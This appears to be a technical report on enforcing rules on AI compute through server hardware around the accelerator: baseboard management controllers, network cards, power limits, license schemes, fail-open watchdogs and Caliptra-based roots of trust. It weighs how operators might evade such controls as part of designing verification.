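# Governing AI computing through server hardware outside the chip: management controllers, network cards, switches and power limits

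## The hardware around an AI chip and what a retrofit can use

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. A frontier model takes thousands of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware as a promising tool for AI policy because accelerators can't be copied like data or code and a few firms dominate their production. A rule on computing might cap the size of a training run, require a license for it, or limit how many accelerators an operator may link together. The operator is whoever runs the data center and has physical access to it. The verifier, who might be a regulator, a supplier or another state, needs a way to know whether the operator follows the rule.

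A control on AI computing can sit inside the accelerator or in the equipment around it, which includes the server's management controller, network cards, switches and power supplies. AI data centers already contain this equipment, and technicians can reprogram or replace much of it without touching the chip. It is therefore suitable for a retrofit, meaning a control added to accelerators or servers after manufacture, with no new chip design. The same access also lets an operator's technicians remove the control.

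Early proposals, in 2023 and 2024, focused on the chip itself. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) called for a secure processor to check rules on the chip and a mechanism that permanently disables the device if someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, kept the same goal but considered more places where the checking could happen. Their version of flexHEG combines a guarantee processor, simple enough for outsiders to audit, with a secure enclosure that protects the equipment from physical tampering. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against the agreed rules. It can then sign a certificate that a workload met a rule, so the developer doesn't have to show anyone the model.

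How much protection such a system needs depends on whether the adversary is covert, breaking the rule only if it expects to escape detection, or overt, breaking it openly.

### An eight-GPU server

Nvidia's DGX H100 weighs 130 kilograms and holds eight H100 accelerators. Two ordinary Intel processors, the host CPUs, run the operating system and manage the accelerators. Nvidia's parts list also includes four switch chips, ten network cards, six power supplies and a management controller.

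The switch chips join the eight accelerators over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators, to form what engineers call the scale-up network. Data bound for another server leaves through a network interface card (NIC) onto the scale-out network, the InfiniBand or Ethernet network that joins servers and racks into a cluster. Eight of the ten cards carry this traffic, one for each accelerator, and the other two handle storage and everyday administration. In Nvidia's later eight-GPU server, the DGX B200, those two are data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors and operating systems. They can therefore filter, encrypt and log traffic independently of the server.

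The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that monitors the server, updates its firmware and turns it on and off. It has its own network port, so administrators can reach it "out-of-band", without going through the server's operating system. The DGX H100 needs at least three working power supplies to boot, and NVIDIA notes that with fewer, only the BMC is available. A control running on the BMC can therefore keep working while the accelerators it governs have no power.

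### A rack that works as one machine

In the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia spread the same parts over a whole rack. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the system lists 18 compute trays, each with four Blackwell accelerators, two host CPUs, four NICs, two DPUs and a BMC. The NVLink switches, which were inside the older server, are now in nine separate trays, and copper cables at the back of the rack connect them to every compute tray. All 72 accelerators share one scale-up network, compared with eight in the older server.

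The power supplies have moved out of the server too. Eight power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to every tray through a shared metal bar. The rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, about twelve times the maximum of a DGX H100. Each shelf has its own management port. Each also has connections for a "power brake" signal, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, a guide to clusters of these racks.

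A cluster of such racks keeps its networks physically separate. NVLink carries traffic within the rack, InfiniBand carries it between racks, and an Ethernet network serves storage and the administrative tasks that users need. The management network is a separate, much slower Ethernet network that links the BMCs of the compute trays, the DPUs and the switch trays. NVIDIA reserves it for devices that should be out of users' physical reach. This isolation keeps cloud customers away from the BMCs but does not restrict the operator, who owns the management network and can unplug it.

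### How much data crosses each boundary

The amount of data that reaches a control depends on where the control sits. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the accelerator and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard connection that carries data to the wider network. All three figures are higher in later generations. The Blackwell Ultra column below draws on StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. The Rubin column follows NVIDIA's current specifications, which are somewhat lower than those it announced in January 2026.

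| Boundary | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its own memory | about 3 TB/s | about 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Accelerator to accelerator, over NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Accelerator to the wider network, both directions | 0.128 TB/s (PCIe) | 0.2 TB/s (network card) | 0.45 TB/s (network cards) |

The H100's PCIe connection has about 4 percent of the bandwidth between the chip and its memory. The network card, at 400 gigabits per second each way, has a little over 3 percent, and for Rubin the network share is closer to 2 percent. The management port of a DGX H100 runs at one gigabit per second, about 1/24,000 of a single accelerator's memory bandwidth. That port is too slow to copy out a running computation, but it is fast enough for temperatures, power readings and commands.

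An accelerator repeatedly fetches numbers from memory, multiplies them and writes the results back. It sends out only the data that another chip needs, and engineers try to keep that amount small because links farther from the chip are slower. Meta, for instance, divided the training of its Llama 3 model among 16,000 H100s according to the bandwidth and delay between them. A device at the network boundary therefore receives only part of the data, and the operator's own software determines which part.

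A job that fits inside one scale-up network does not need the scale-out network, so it can avoid any control in the NICs. This exempts jobs of up to eight accelerators on the DGX H100 and up to 72 much more powerful ones on the NVL72. The exemption matters less for the largest training runs, because a run with as many accelerators as Llama 3's would still fill more than 220 NVL72 racks and have to send data between them constantly.

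Controls outside the chip can observe the data flowing between accelerators, which shows that they are working on one job and how they have divided it. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator in a distributed job, looked at alone, may appear to do nothing more than standard matrix multiplication. Outside controls also take less computing power. They roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3 percent for its NVLink traffic and about half a percent for its PCIe traffic.

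A network card can also read the accelerator's memory over PCIe through direct memory access, a feature that lets one device read another's memory without involving the CPU. This recovers some of the detail the card misses by being outside the chip, but the reads pass through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to fake them. When they wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which shields an accelerator's data from the rest of the server, also blocked such access by third-party devices.

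### Observing, attesting and acting

A control can observe, attest or act, and proposals often conflate these jobs. Observing means taking readings of power, traffic or memory. Attesting means producing a signed statement of what a device is and which firmware it runs. Acting means throttling the accelerator, blocking its traffic or switching it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) similarly sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its readiness ratings vary widely. Coarse power monitoring is rated as deployable now, while a tamper-resistant meter of computation on the chip still requires research and development.

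Power equipment can limit any accelerator, whatever software it runs, because every chip needs electricity, but it is of little use for identifying what the accelerator is running. The DGX B200 server already limits power when cables are disconnected. According to NVIDIA, disconnecting two or three of its six power cables lowers the maximum for each accelerator from 1,000 watts to 800, and disconnecting a fourth shuts the server down. Power readings are hard to falsify without physically changing the equipment, but they don't identify the software that used the power, and a legal job and a forbidden one may draw the same amount.

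The baseboard management controller (BMC) can read the board's power measurements and turn off the whole server. A shutdown stops all eight accelerators, even if only one was used to break a rule. The BMC also sits off the data path, the route that data must take to enter or leave the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker can more easily feed false readings to a component in that position.

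All traffic between servers passes through a NIC or DPU. The card can record that traffic, and many current cards have hardware to encrypt it, so the card can block connections between its accelerator and machines that the verifier has not approved. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outsiders to modify. However, blocking these connections does not stop an isolated accelerator, or a group joined by NVLink, from computing.

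NVLink switches cover that gap, since data moving between compute trays in an NVL72 has to pass through them. NVIDIA equips each switch tray with a BMC that supports recovery and can attest to the tray's firmware. This attestation does not show what the accelerators are computing.

The host CPU can provide the most information about what a workload is doing, because it sends the accelerators their instructions. It can also attest to the software it has loaded, but the operator chooses that software and can load something else.

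None of these components does all three jobs well, so a serious scheme would probably combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of how states could check each other's AI projects, cites this redundancy as one advantage of off-chip devices. It proposes network taps that log a random sample of the data passing between servers, along with sensors that take analog readings.

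### Four ways to add a control, and how long they take

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between new silicon, added hardware, new firmware and new software. Options later in that list tend to be less secure but faster to deploy.

New silicon means putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's circuit board or on the chip itself. This gives the processor the best access to data, and signals that never leave the chip are hard for an attacker to alter. It requires the manufacturer's help and doesn't work for chips already sold. This route is estimated to take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work, which is the sum of two periods. The first, one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs, is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. The second, 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier, comes from an analysis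 of Nvidia's installed computing power by the research institute Epoch AI.

The second number assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its past rate of about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, the chips in place when a new generation launches fall to about a tenth of total computing power after 2.7 years, even if nobody retires any. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, this would take about five and a half years. A new generation also makes up only part of sales at first. Nvidia expected Vera Rubin systems to bring in about 20 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter when shipments began, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and that was the fastest ramp in the company's history.

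Ansari cites an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy. The total of 5.5 to 8 years falls in the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range. Onni Aarne is an author of both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Software is the quickest route. A program on the host CPU can log the code and data that go into a training run, and a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of the processor, can sign the log with keys held in hardware. The signed log can support a claim about what ran, but it cannot prevent an operator from running something else without the logging program. Petrie and Aarne think the method may suffice for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to evade the rules, but probably not against a sophisticated actor with free physical access.

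Firmware, the low-level code inside a device, is hard to replace on many devices because they use Secure Boot, which runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. This blocks changes by the operator, and also by the regulator unless the manufacturer cooperates. That manufacturer need not be the accelerator's designer, since other companies make some of the components around it. With a manufacturer's help, new firmware could require an accelerator to obtain a new license periodically to keep working. An attacker with physical access to an unprotected device can still get unsigned firmware accepted by disturbing the supply voltage at the moment of the signature check.

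In the narrow sense, a retrofit is added hardware. The simplest kind measures the server from outside, as an existing flexHEG prototype does with power. Another kind plugs into a free PCIe slot. Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists room for up to eight PCIe drives in each compute tray, and NVIDIA's own version of the tray uses four such drives, so there may well be space. The most thorough kind replaces the NIC or the management controller with a purpose-built version.

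Petrie and Aarne estimate that retrofitted hardware or a firmware update would take two to four years if integration proves straightforward. They envision a project costing $10 million to $100 million that produces an enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of each computation, and software that checks the record against the rules. Each depends on the one before, though teams could develop many parts in parallel. If the result needs long preparation to fit modern servers, deployment has to wait for the accelerator designers, and the retrofit loses its time advantage over new chips. That advantage is uncertain even on Petrie and Aarne's own figures, since a slow retrofit could take four years and the fastest new silicon 3.7.

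The shorter estimate is also for weaker protection. The planned enclosure is tamper-evident, meaning it shows afterwards that someone opened it. This may deter a covert adversary but would not stop an overt one.

A retrofit also depends on cooperation from operators. The large cloud companies have their own network cards and methods of configuring clusters, and replacing these with a flexHEG version would be possible but costly. A management controller is less critical to performance, and on some newer servers it sits on a module that technicians can swap without changing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne advise developers who expect little help from operators to start with the less disruptive components and accept weaker security and fewer capabilities.

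## Baseboard management controllers as hosts for governance software

A BMC already has its own processor, a network port and control over the server's power, which is most of what a simple enforcement program needs. A governance agent would be one more program on the BMC. It would send readings to a verifier and slow or shut down the server if the operator lost permission to run it.

### What a BMC can read and change

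NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a manual for software that manages power across DGX servers, lists what a program can do through the BMC of a DGX B200. For each accelerator, the program can read the current power draw, temperature and total energy used, and can set a power limit. In NVIDIA's example, the default limit is 700 watts and the allowed range is 200 to 1,000 watts.

The BMC also keeps a list of firmware versions. In NVIDIA's example for the DGX B300, a later eight-GPU server, the list has 66 entries. An administrator can use the BMC to install new firmware on the accelerator board, the power supplies, the PCIe switches and the BMC itself.

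Some of this information reaches the BMC over side buses, slow connections separate from the ones that carry the accelerator's data. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) describes how the company, which runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects websites, used one when adding GPUs to servers it already owned. Its engineers found a side bus in the motherboard's schematics that led to the GPU's slot, and used it to read the card's temperature sensor and a small memory chip that stores the maker, model, part number and serial number. After they described the card in a short configuration file, the BMC published these details alongside its other readings.

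The server's designer decides how much information the controller receives. Oxide, which designs its own servers, uses a "service processor" instead of a conventional BMC. *RFD 88*, an Oxide design document, assigns the temperature sensors and fans to this processor and has it cut the main power if it can't keep the chips below their maximum temperature. The document leaves most of the hardware inventory to the host CPU. A governance agent on the service processor could shut the server down, but it would depend on the operator's own software to identify much of the server's hardware.

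Administrators reach a BMC through two main protocols. The older one, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), uses short coded commands. With Redfish, a newer standard from the industry body DMTF, a program requests a web address and gets back readable text, or sends new text to change a setting. A third protocol, PLDM (Platform Level Data Model), connects the BMC to other components inside the server. NVIDIA, for example, uses it to load firmware onto its BlueField DPUs.

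None of these protocols proves that a reading is true. *Cnuas* (2026), an emulator for racks of AI servers, runs real BMC firmware on a simulated controller chip. The firmware answers IPMI and Redfish requests as usual and turns a simulated server on and off. This allows anyone to test a governance agent without buying a rack, but it also means that a verifier can't tell from well-formed network responses alone whether a real server sent them.

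### From verified boot to a signed report

The agent must first prove that it is the approved program. When the BMC starts, a separate security chip, called the root of trust, can check the firmware's signature. Nvidia includes such a chip for the BMC of the DGX B300 and blocks the installation of unsigned firmware.

A valid signature is not enough if the controller still accepts an older firmware version, signed before the agent existed. The DGX B300 normally installs only firmware newer than what it has, but NVIDIA gives administrators an option to override this check. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the usual defense, a counter in secure memory that sets the lowest permitted version and can only go up. The device would include the counter's value in its signed statement, so that the verifier knows the old firmware can no longer run.

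Next, the agent has to identify the accelerators, but some BMCs can't see them until the server is on. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* explains that, by design, the H100 board is missing from the BMC's inventory while the server is off. The agent would have to let the server start, take the inventory, and only then decide whether the accelerators may do any work.

A serial number read from a memory chip is also weak evidence, since an operator could copy it onto another chip. A better method would be to send the accelerator a random number and have it sign the number with a key that never leaves the chip. That requires a working connection between the BMC and the accelerator's security functions, which the accelerator designer controls.

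The agent then collects power, energy and temperature readings over time. These readings can be wrong even when no one has tampered with them. NVIDIA tells administrators that a server's power readings can freeze, and that they should take several readings and reset the BMC if the values don't change. If the agent treated every frozen reading as a violation, it would penalize operators for a software bug, but if it ignored them all, an operator could pass off tampering as the bug. A verifier could compare fault rates between operators and check suspicious servers against a separate power meter, though this would take more staff and equipment than relying on the BMC alone.

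Finally, the agent signs a report. It would contain the firmware version, the accelerators' identities, the readings, and a fresh random number from the verifier so that the operator can't resend an old report. The signature shows which controller produced the report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the readings are accurate. If a technician feeds a false value into the side bus or the power-measuring circuits, the agent will sign it.

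Even an accurate report reveals little about the computation. Eight accelerators drawing 700 watts each for a month use about 4,000 kilowatt-hours, whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a replaceable management module, which plugs in through PCIe, might be able to read the accelerators' memory as well. That would give the agent much more information, but it would also give a simple controller access to the developer's model, which operators have good reason to resist.

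### Licenses and the length of a license

The agent described so far only reports. To enforce a rule, it needs a trigger, and most proposals use the expiry of a license. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into three parts: the license, a meter that tracks use, and throttling when the license expires.

Petrie has worked out a detailed licensing scheme for firmware on the accelerator itself. Each license is a small signed file that contains the identity of the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and a license number. The chip accepts the file if the device identity matches, the allowance is reasonable, the regulator's signature is valid and the license number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another license.

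A BMC could follow nearly the same procedure, but it would need a different meter, because the readings NVIDIA lists for its BMCs include energy but not clock cycles. An idle server uses little of its energy allowance, so an operator could leave machines idle, save the allowance and use it after the regulator had stopped issuing licenses. An expiry date would prevent this, provided the BMC has a clock the operator can't set back.

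The record of used licenses also needs protection, because an operator who could restore an earlier copy of the BMC's memory could use the same license again. Petrie suggests one-way fuses, tiny links in the chip that it can burn but not repair, and guesses that an accelerator may have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, 100 fuses would last almost two years with weekly licenses but little more than three months with daily ones. Alternatively, the device could generate a random request each time it needs a license and accept only a license that answers that request. It would then need no lasting record, but every restart would require contact with the regulator.

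Restarts are a bigger problem for a BMC than for an accelerator. In Petrie's design, the unused part of a license is lost when the chip powers down. Administrators reset BMCs after firmware updates or when they stop responding, often while the accelerators are busy. The same rule on a BMC would therefore waste licenses during routine maintenance. To avoid this, the BMC would have to store the remaining allowance in memory that survives a reset and that the operator can't alter.

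The regulator doesn't need a live connection to the server. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for licenses on physical media and manual renewals. Petrie notes that an operator could collect the identities of disconnected chips and apply for licenses by email. This suits BMCs, which normally sit on an isolated management network. To stop a server, the regulator withholds the next license, so the operator gains nothing by blocking messages.

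License length determines how soon this takes effect. If the agent requests a new license when half of the current one remains and adds the new period to the end, a server that renewed just before the regulator stopped issuing licenses could keep running for one and a half license periods. The table applies this calculation to 2,000 eight-GPU servers, which hold as many accelerators as Meta used to train Llama 3, assuming one license per server and no stockpiling.

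| License length | Longest running time after renewals stop | Renewal outage that every server survives | Licenses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 days | 12 hours | 730,000 |
| 1 week | 10.5 days | 3.5 days | about 104,000 |
| 30 days | 45 days | 15 days | about 24,000 |
| 90 days | 135 days | 45 days | about 8,000 |

Software can easily issue 730,000 licenses a year, so outages are probably a bigger problem for the operator than paperwork. With daily licenses, a weekend-long fault at the regulator would shut down the whole cluster. With 90-day licenses, a training run could continue for more than four months after the regulator decided to stop it, which may be long enough to finish. Petrie's sample license falls between these, lasting just under a week (10^15 clock cycles at 1.7 gigahertz).

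An operator who can save up licenses can run the device for longer, regardless of how long each license lasts. Petrie proposes issuing new licenses only after the device has proved that it used the old ones.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) distinguishes a license for particular actions, such as a very large training run, from a license to use the device at all, which amounts to a remote off-switch. A BMC can't distinguish a large training run from other work, so the agent could enforce only the second kind, which is harder politically. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states won't accept another country's power to turn off their computers. Licenses that need signatures from several countries would divide that power among them, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

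### Throttling the server and turning it off

When a license lapses, the mildest response is a lower power limit. On NVIDIA's DGX B300, the limit can come from the accelerator's firmware, software on the host CPU, or an out-of-band channel of the kind the BMC uses. The accelerator follows the lowest limit, so a user who controls the operating system can't raise power above the out-of-band limit. In NVIDIA's example, an administrator caps the whole server at 6 kilowatts, and the limit for an accelerator falls from 700 watts to 562.

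However, a power limit cannot stop the work. In NVIDIA's example, a request for 50 watts returns an error because the minimum is 200. Eight accelerators at the minimum could still draw 1.6 kilowatts, more than a quarter of their usual 5.6. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. An agent on a BMC couldn't get close to that by lowering the power limit to the minimum, so it would have to switch the server off.

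The BMC can shut the server down in two ways. According to NVIDIA, a graceful shutdown of the DGX GB200 lets the operating system close its programs first, while a forced one cuts the power immediately. It would be sensible for an agent to warn the operator, allow time to save the training run, request a graceful shutdown and use force only if that failed. The agent could also set the server to stay off when power returns after an outage.

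Keeping the server off is harder, because an administrator can send the BMC a command to turn it on again. The agent would have to be part of the service that carries out power commands, and reject them while no license is valid. OpenBMC, the open-source firmware that Cloudflare uses, has such a service. A physical power button would also have to go through that service.

Ordinary maintenance can also remove a limit. Lenovo's *GPU power capping settings (trained technician only)* instructs technicians to write down the power cap before they replace a server's main board and re-enter it afterwards. A governance limit should not depend on a technician remembering to restore it, so the new board would need to start in its most restricted state and stay there until it received a license.

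### What happens when the BMC stops

All of this assumes that the BMC is running. An operator's simplest attack may be to stop it, which works if the accelerators keep running without it (the control fails open) but not if they stop too (the control fails closed).

Most of the available documentation suggests that servers fail open, meaning that they keep running when the BMC stops working. Dell says that restarting its controller, the iDRAC, does not affect the running operating system. A technician can trigger the restart by holding a button on the server for at least 16 seconds. The fans then go to full speed, and the controller takes a minute or more to return. These instructions apply to many models, including the eight-GPU PowerEdge XE9680. Dell offers the restart as a fix for controllers that have stopped responding, so a server evidently can keep working while its BMC is hung.

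OpenBMC's developers planned for the same behavior. Geissler (2020), in *BMC Reset with Host Booted*, describes a test in which the BMC restarts and the host must continue "without issue". When the BMC returns, it uses IPMI or PLDM to check whether the host is running and updates its own records to match. IBM's servers also have a register in which the host records, during startup, that it no longer needs the BMC. If the BMC finds that record, it leaves the host alone even when the host doesn't respond.

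There are exceptions. NVIDIA warns that forcing a restart of a second controller in the GB200, for the accelerator board, may restart the host or cause data loss. IBM's *Performing a factory reset* states that restoring the BMC's original settings while the host is running shuts the system down at once. Geissler also lets each manufacturer decide how the BMC handles an unresponsive host, and some choose to reboot it.

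Failing open is reasonable for a commercial server, since a fault in a small management chip shouldn't interrupt a customer's work, but it is a serious weakness for governance. An operator who disables the BMC after the server has started may be able to keep the accelerators running without metering or license enforcement until the next restart.

To fail closed, the server would need a watchdog timer outside the BMC that cuts the main power unless it receives a regular signal from the agent. The signal should be a signed message that the agent sends only after checking the license. If any signal from the BMC were enough, an operator could install firmware that only reset the timer. Oxide's design shows that a management processor can control the main power, but in most existing servers the timer would be extra hardware, and technicians could bypass it unless it was inside a protected enclosure.

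The timer must also allow for maintenance. Dell's restart takes a minute or more and IBM's factory reset up to 15 minutes, so a limit of half an hour would cover both. Real failures would be more disruptive. If each BMC failed once every five years, a cluster of 2,000 servers would have 400 failures a year, more than one a day. Each would turn off eight healthy accelerators and could interrupt a job running on thousands. A longer timer, or a low power limit before the shutdown, would reduce the damage but also give a cheating operator more time.

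### Who controls the firmware

Cloudflare's work suggests that running governance software on a BMC is technically manageable, since its engineers added a new GPU's readings to the BMC without waiting for the server's manufacturer. They also value OpenBMC because outsiders can inspect it, and a verifier would want the same of a governance agent. But Cloudflare chose OpenBMC so that it could change the firmware whenever it likes. An operator that can add a temperature sensor this way can also leave out the governance agent, or write one that always reports compliance.

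The verifier would therefore need some control over which firmware the BMC accepts. It could hold one of the signing keys, or approve particular versions and require a signed statement that the BMC is running one of them. Either method would limit what Cloudflare gained from OpenBMC, because each change to a fan setting might need outside approval. Engineers could reduce the need for approvals by putting the agent in a separate, locked part of the firmware. But the rest of the BMC would still supply the agent's readings and carry out its commands, so the verifier couldn't ignore changes there.

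Even on servers that accept only the manufacturer's firmware, the operator's administrator has wide powers. On the GB200, the administrator can erase the event logs, turn off write protection and restore factory settings. NVIDIA lists administrator, operator and read-only accounts. A governance agent would need an account that lets an outside party overrule the administrator, and none of these is meant for that.

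The firmware also has to withstand attackers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware that is common across the industry. American Megatrends (AMI), which makes the firmware, has since patched them and coordinated the fixes with its customers. NVIDIA published its own security notices at the same time so that its customers could act sooner.

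Other protections are optional or not yet available. On the GB200, NVIDIA recommends turning on write protection after each firmware update and disabling IPMI where administrators don't need it for remote management. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* says that a privileged user of a GB300 server can send IPMI commands to its BMC from inside the machine, and that later firmware will include a way to restrict this.

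A patch helps only once the operator installs it. Licenses could speed up installation, since the agent reports its firmware version and the regulator could refuse to renew a license if that version has known flaws. The regulator would then have to approve security fixes within days, for every manufacturer and for operators like Cloudflare that build their own firmware. Otherwise, the approval process would leave servers exposed for longer than they are now.

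## Open Compute Project roots of trust and replaceable control boards

A verifier could more easily install its own firmware on a BMC if the controller were on a separate board. The Open Compute Project (OCP), a cross-industry effort to standardize server components, specifies such a board, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). Server motherboards traditionally held all the key components. As Cloudflare (2023) explains, the module takes management and security functions off the motherboard, so a company can develop them separately and use the same firmware in different servers. The governance agent could also run on this module.

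### The board and its connections

*Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a module that Lenovo and Cloudflare designed together. Its connections to the motherboard include PCIe and USB for data, I2C and I3C for sensor readings and simple commands, and SPI for the flash chips that store firmware. JTAG allows debugging, and NC-SI lets the BMC share one of the server's ordinary network cards.

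A server also has many single-purpose control signals, such as power and reset. The standard combines them into one serial link, LTPI. Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) describes a design with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, at each end of the link. Engineers can adapt the same hardware to different servers by reconfiguring the FPGAs. But one of the FPGAs is on the motherboard, and an operator who reprogrammed it might get the server to ignore a shutdown signal from the control board. The verifier would therefore need proof of that FPGA's configuration as well as the BMC's firmware.

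The current version of the Open Compute Project standard, 2.1, added vertical boards and functions for machines that hold two servers. Antmicro was still designing for it in April 2026. Flex (2025), an electronics manufacturer, offers boards for both 2.0 and 2.1.

Petrie and Aarne report that the control board in Nvidia's NVL72 has the same electrical interfaces as the standard board but is 10 percent smaller, so a supplier could reuse a standard circuit but would have to fit it into less space. Other companies have already made control boards for servers with Nvidia's chips. Electronics Media carried an announcement that Axiado, which makes security chips, had demonstrated its cards in an Inventec GB200 server and in an Intel-based server. A trade-show demonstration does not prove that the cards would work in a running cluster, but it suggests that Nvidia need not build the board itself.

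### From a secret in the chip to a signed answer

On Flex's boards, the root of trust is a separate chip next to the BMC. *Caliptra*, a specification from the open-hardware consortium CHIPS Alliance, states that an attacker with reasonable skill and physical access can defeat such a chip by placing a device on the wires to the flash memory. A root of trust inside the chip it protects is much harder to bypass.

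Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust of this kind, which chipmakers can build into processors, accelerators, network cards and BMCs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) lists the complete design at about 1.64 million logic gates, which is tiny compared with an accelerator that has tens of billions of transistors.

In the factory, the chip receives a long random number and stores it in fuses in scrambled form. At each cold start (a start from power-off), the hardware unscrambles the number, derives a private key from it and erases the unscrambled copy. Caliptra can sign with the key, but software can't read it. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key, and this becomes the chip's permanent identity.

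The owner can then add its own randomness to Caliptra, which has two 16-byte slots that can each be filled only once. Filling either slot gives the chip a new local identity at the next restart. This protects the owner from a thief who learned the factory secret before delivery, since the thief could imitate the permanent identity but not the new local one.

Caliptra next measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each stage before it runs. It uses these hashes to derive a secret for each stage:

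```
secret 1 = mix(device secret, hash of stage 1, security state, owner's key)
secret 2 = mix(secret 1, hash of stage 2)
```

Here "mix" is a one-way function, and the security state records whether features such as debugging are on. Changing a single byte of stage 1 changes both secrets and the signing keys that Caliptra derives from them. Stage 1 does not pass its secret to stage 2, so compromised stage 2 firmware can't rewrite the record of what ran before it.

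Each key signs the certificate for the next one, which produces a chain:

| Certificate | Signer | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identity | Manufacturer | This is a genuine chip |
| Local identity | Permanent identity key | This chip holds the owner's added randomness |
| Stage 1 | Local identity key | Which first-stage firmware, security state and owner's key it has |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 key | Which main firmware it runs |

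Caliptra also records hashes of the chip's other firmware, but it has room for only eight until its own main firmware is running. If the chip exceeds that number, it must disable attestation until the next cold start.

A verifier can request the results through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a DMTF standard for checking a device's identity and firmware. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the exchange for a switch tray in the GB200 rack. The verifier sends the tray's BMC a fresh random number and requests a component's measurements. The BMC forwards the request to that component's root of trust, a separate chip that signs the measurements together with the random number. The verifier then checks the certificate chain back to Nvidia's certificate authority and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. It can do this for the BMC, the host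 CPU's startup firmware, an FPGA and both switch chips.

The BMC can't forge these signatures, but it can block their delivery. The random number is optional on one of the tray's interfaces. If a request omits it, the BMC generates one, so a verifier should always send its own.

Honest operators will sometimes fail the comparison. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* gives one set of values for both switch chips, but notes that they may briefly run different firmware during an update.

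### Which hardware has these protections

The clearest examples of Caliptra in products are management controllers. ASPEED announced in June 2026 that its AST2700 BMC and three related chips use Caliptra 2.x, according to Magazine Industry USA's *ASPEED and Cupola360 Showcase Integrated Data Center Management* (2026). ServeTheHome has shown an AST2700 on a DC-SCM board, and Axiado includes Caliptra in its server control chip. But both of Flex's boards use the older AST2600, so a board can meet the latest DC-SCM standard without Caliptra in its BMC.

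There is less public evidence of Caliptra adoption in accelerators, CPUs and network cards. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require the technology in all compute and networking chips for their data centers. Shortly before 2026, ABI Research named Marvell and Nuvoton as implied adopters but noted that no vendor had announced a specific product line.

A device can answer SPDM challenges without Caliptra. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch, the BlueField-3 DPU and three generations of ConnectX network cards that do so. The oldest of those cards, ConnectX-7, was on the market before the first Caliptra release, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) dates to February 2024. A verifier willing to trust NVIDIA's own root of trust could therefore start with equipment already in data centers.

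Two other open designs are Microsoft's Project Cerberus and Google's OpenTitan. Cerberus is a separate chip that guards the flash memory from which a processor loads its firmware. It can protect a processor that has no root of trust of its own, but it shares the weakness of other separate chips. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners launched in 2019, is a design for a complete root-of-trust chip. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports Google's announcement that the chip now ships in two Dell Chromebooks, as well as plans to use it in Google's data centers later in 2026. A new control board could carry any of the three designs, with Caliptra inside its BMC and the others as separate chips, but none would give a root of trust to an existing accelerator that lacks one.

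### Outside reviews of the firmware

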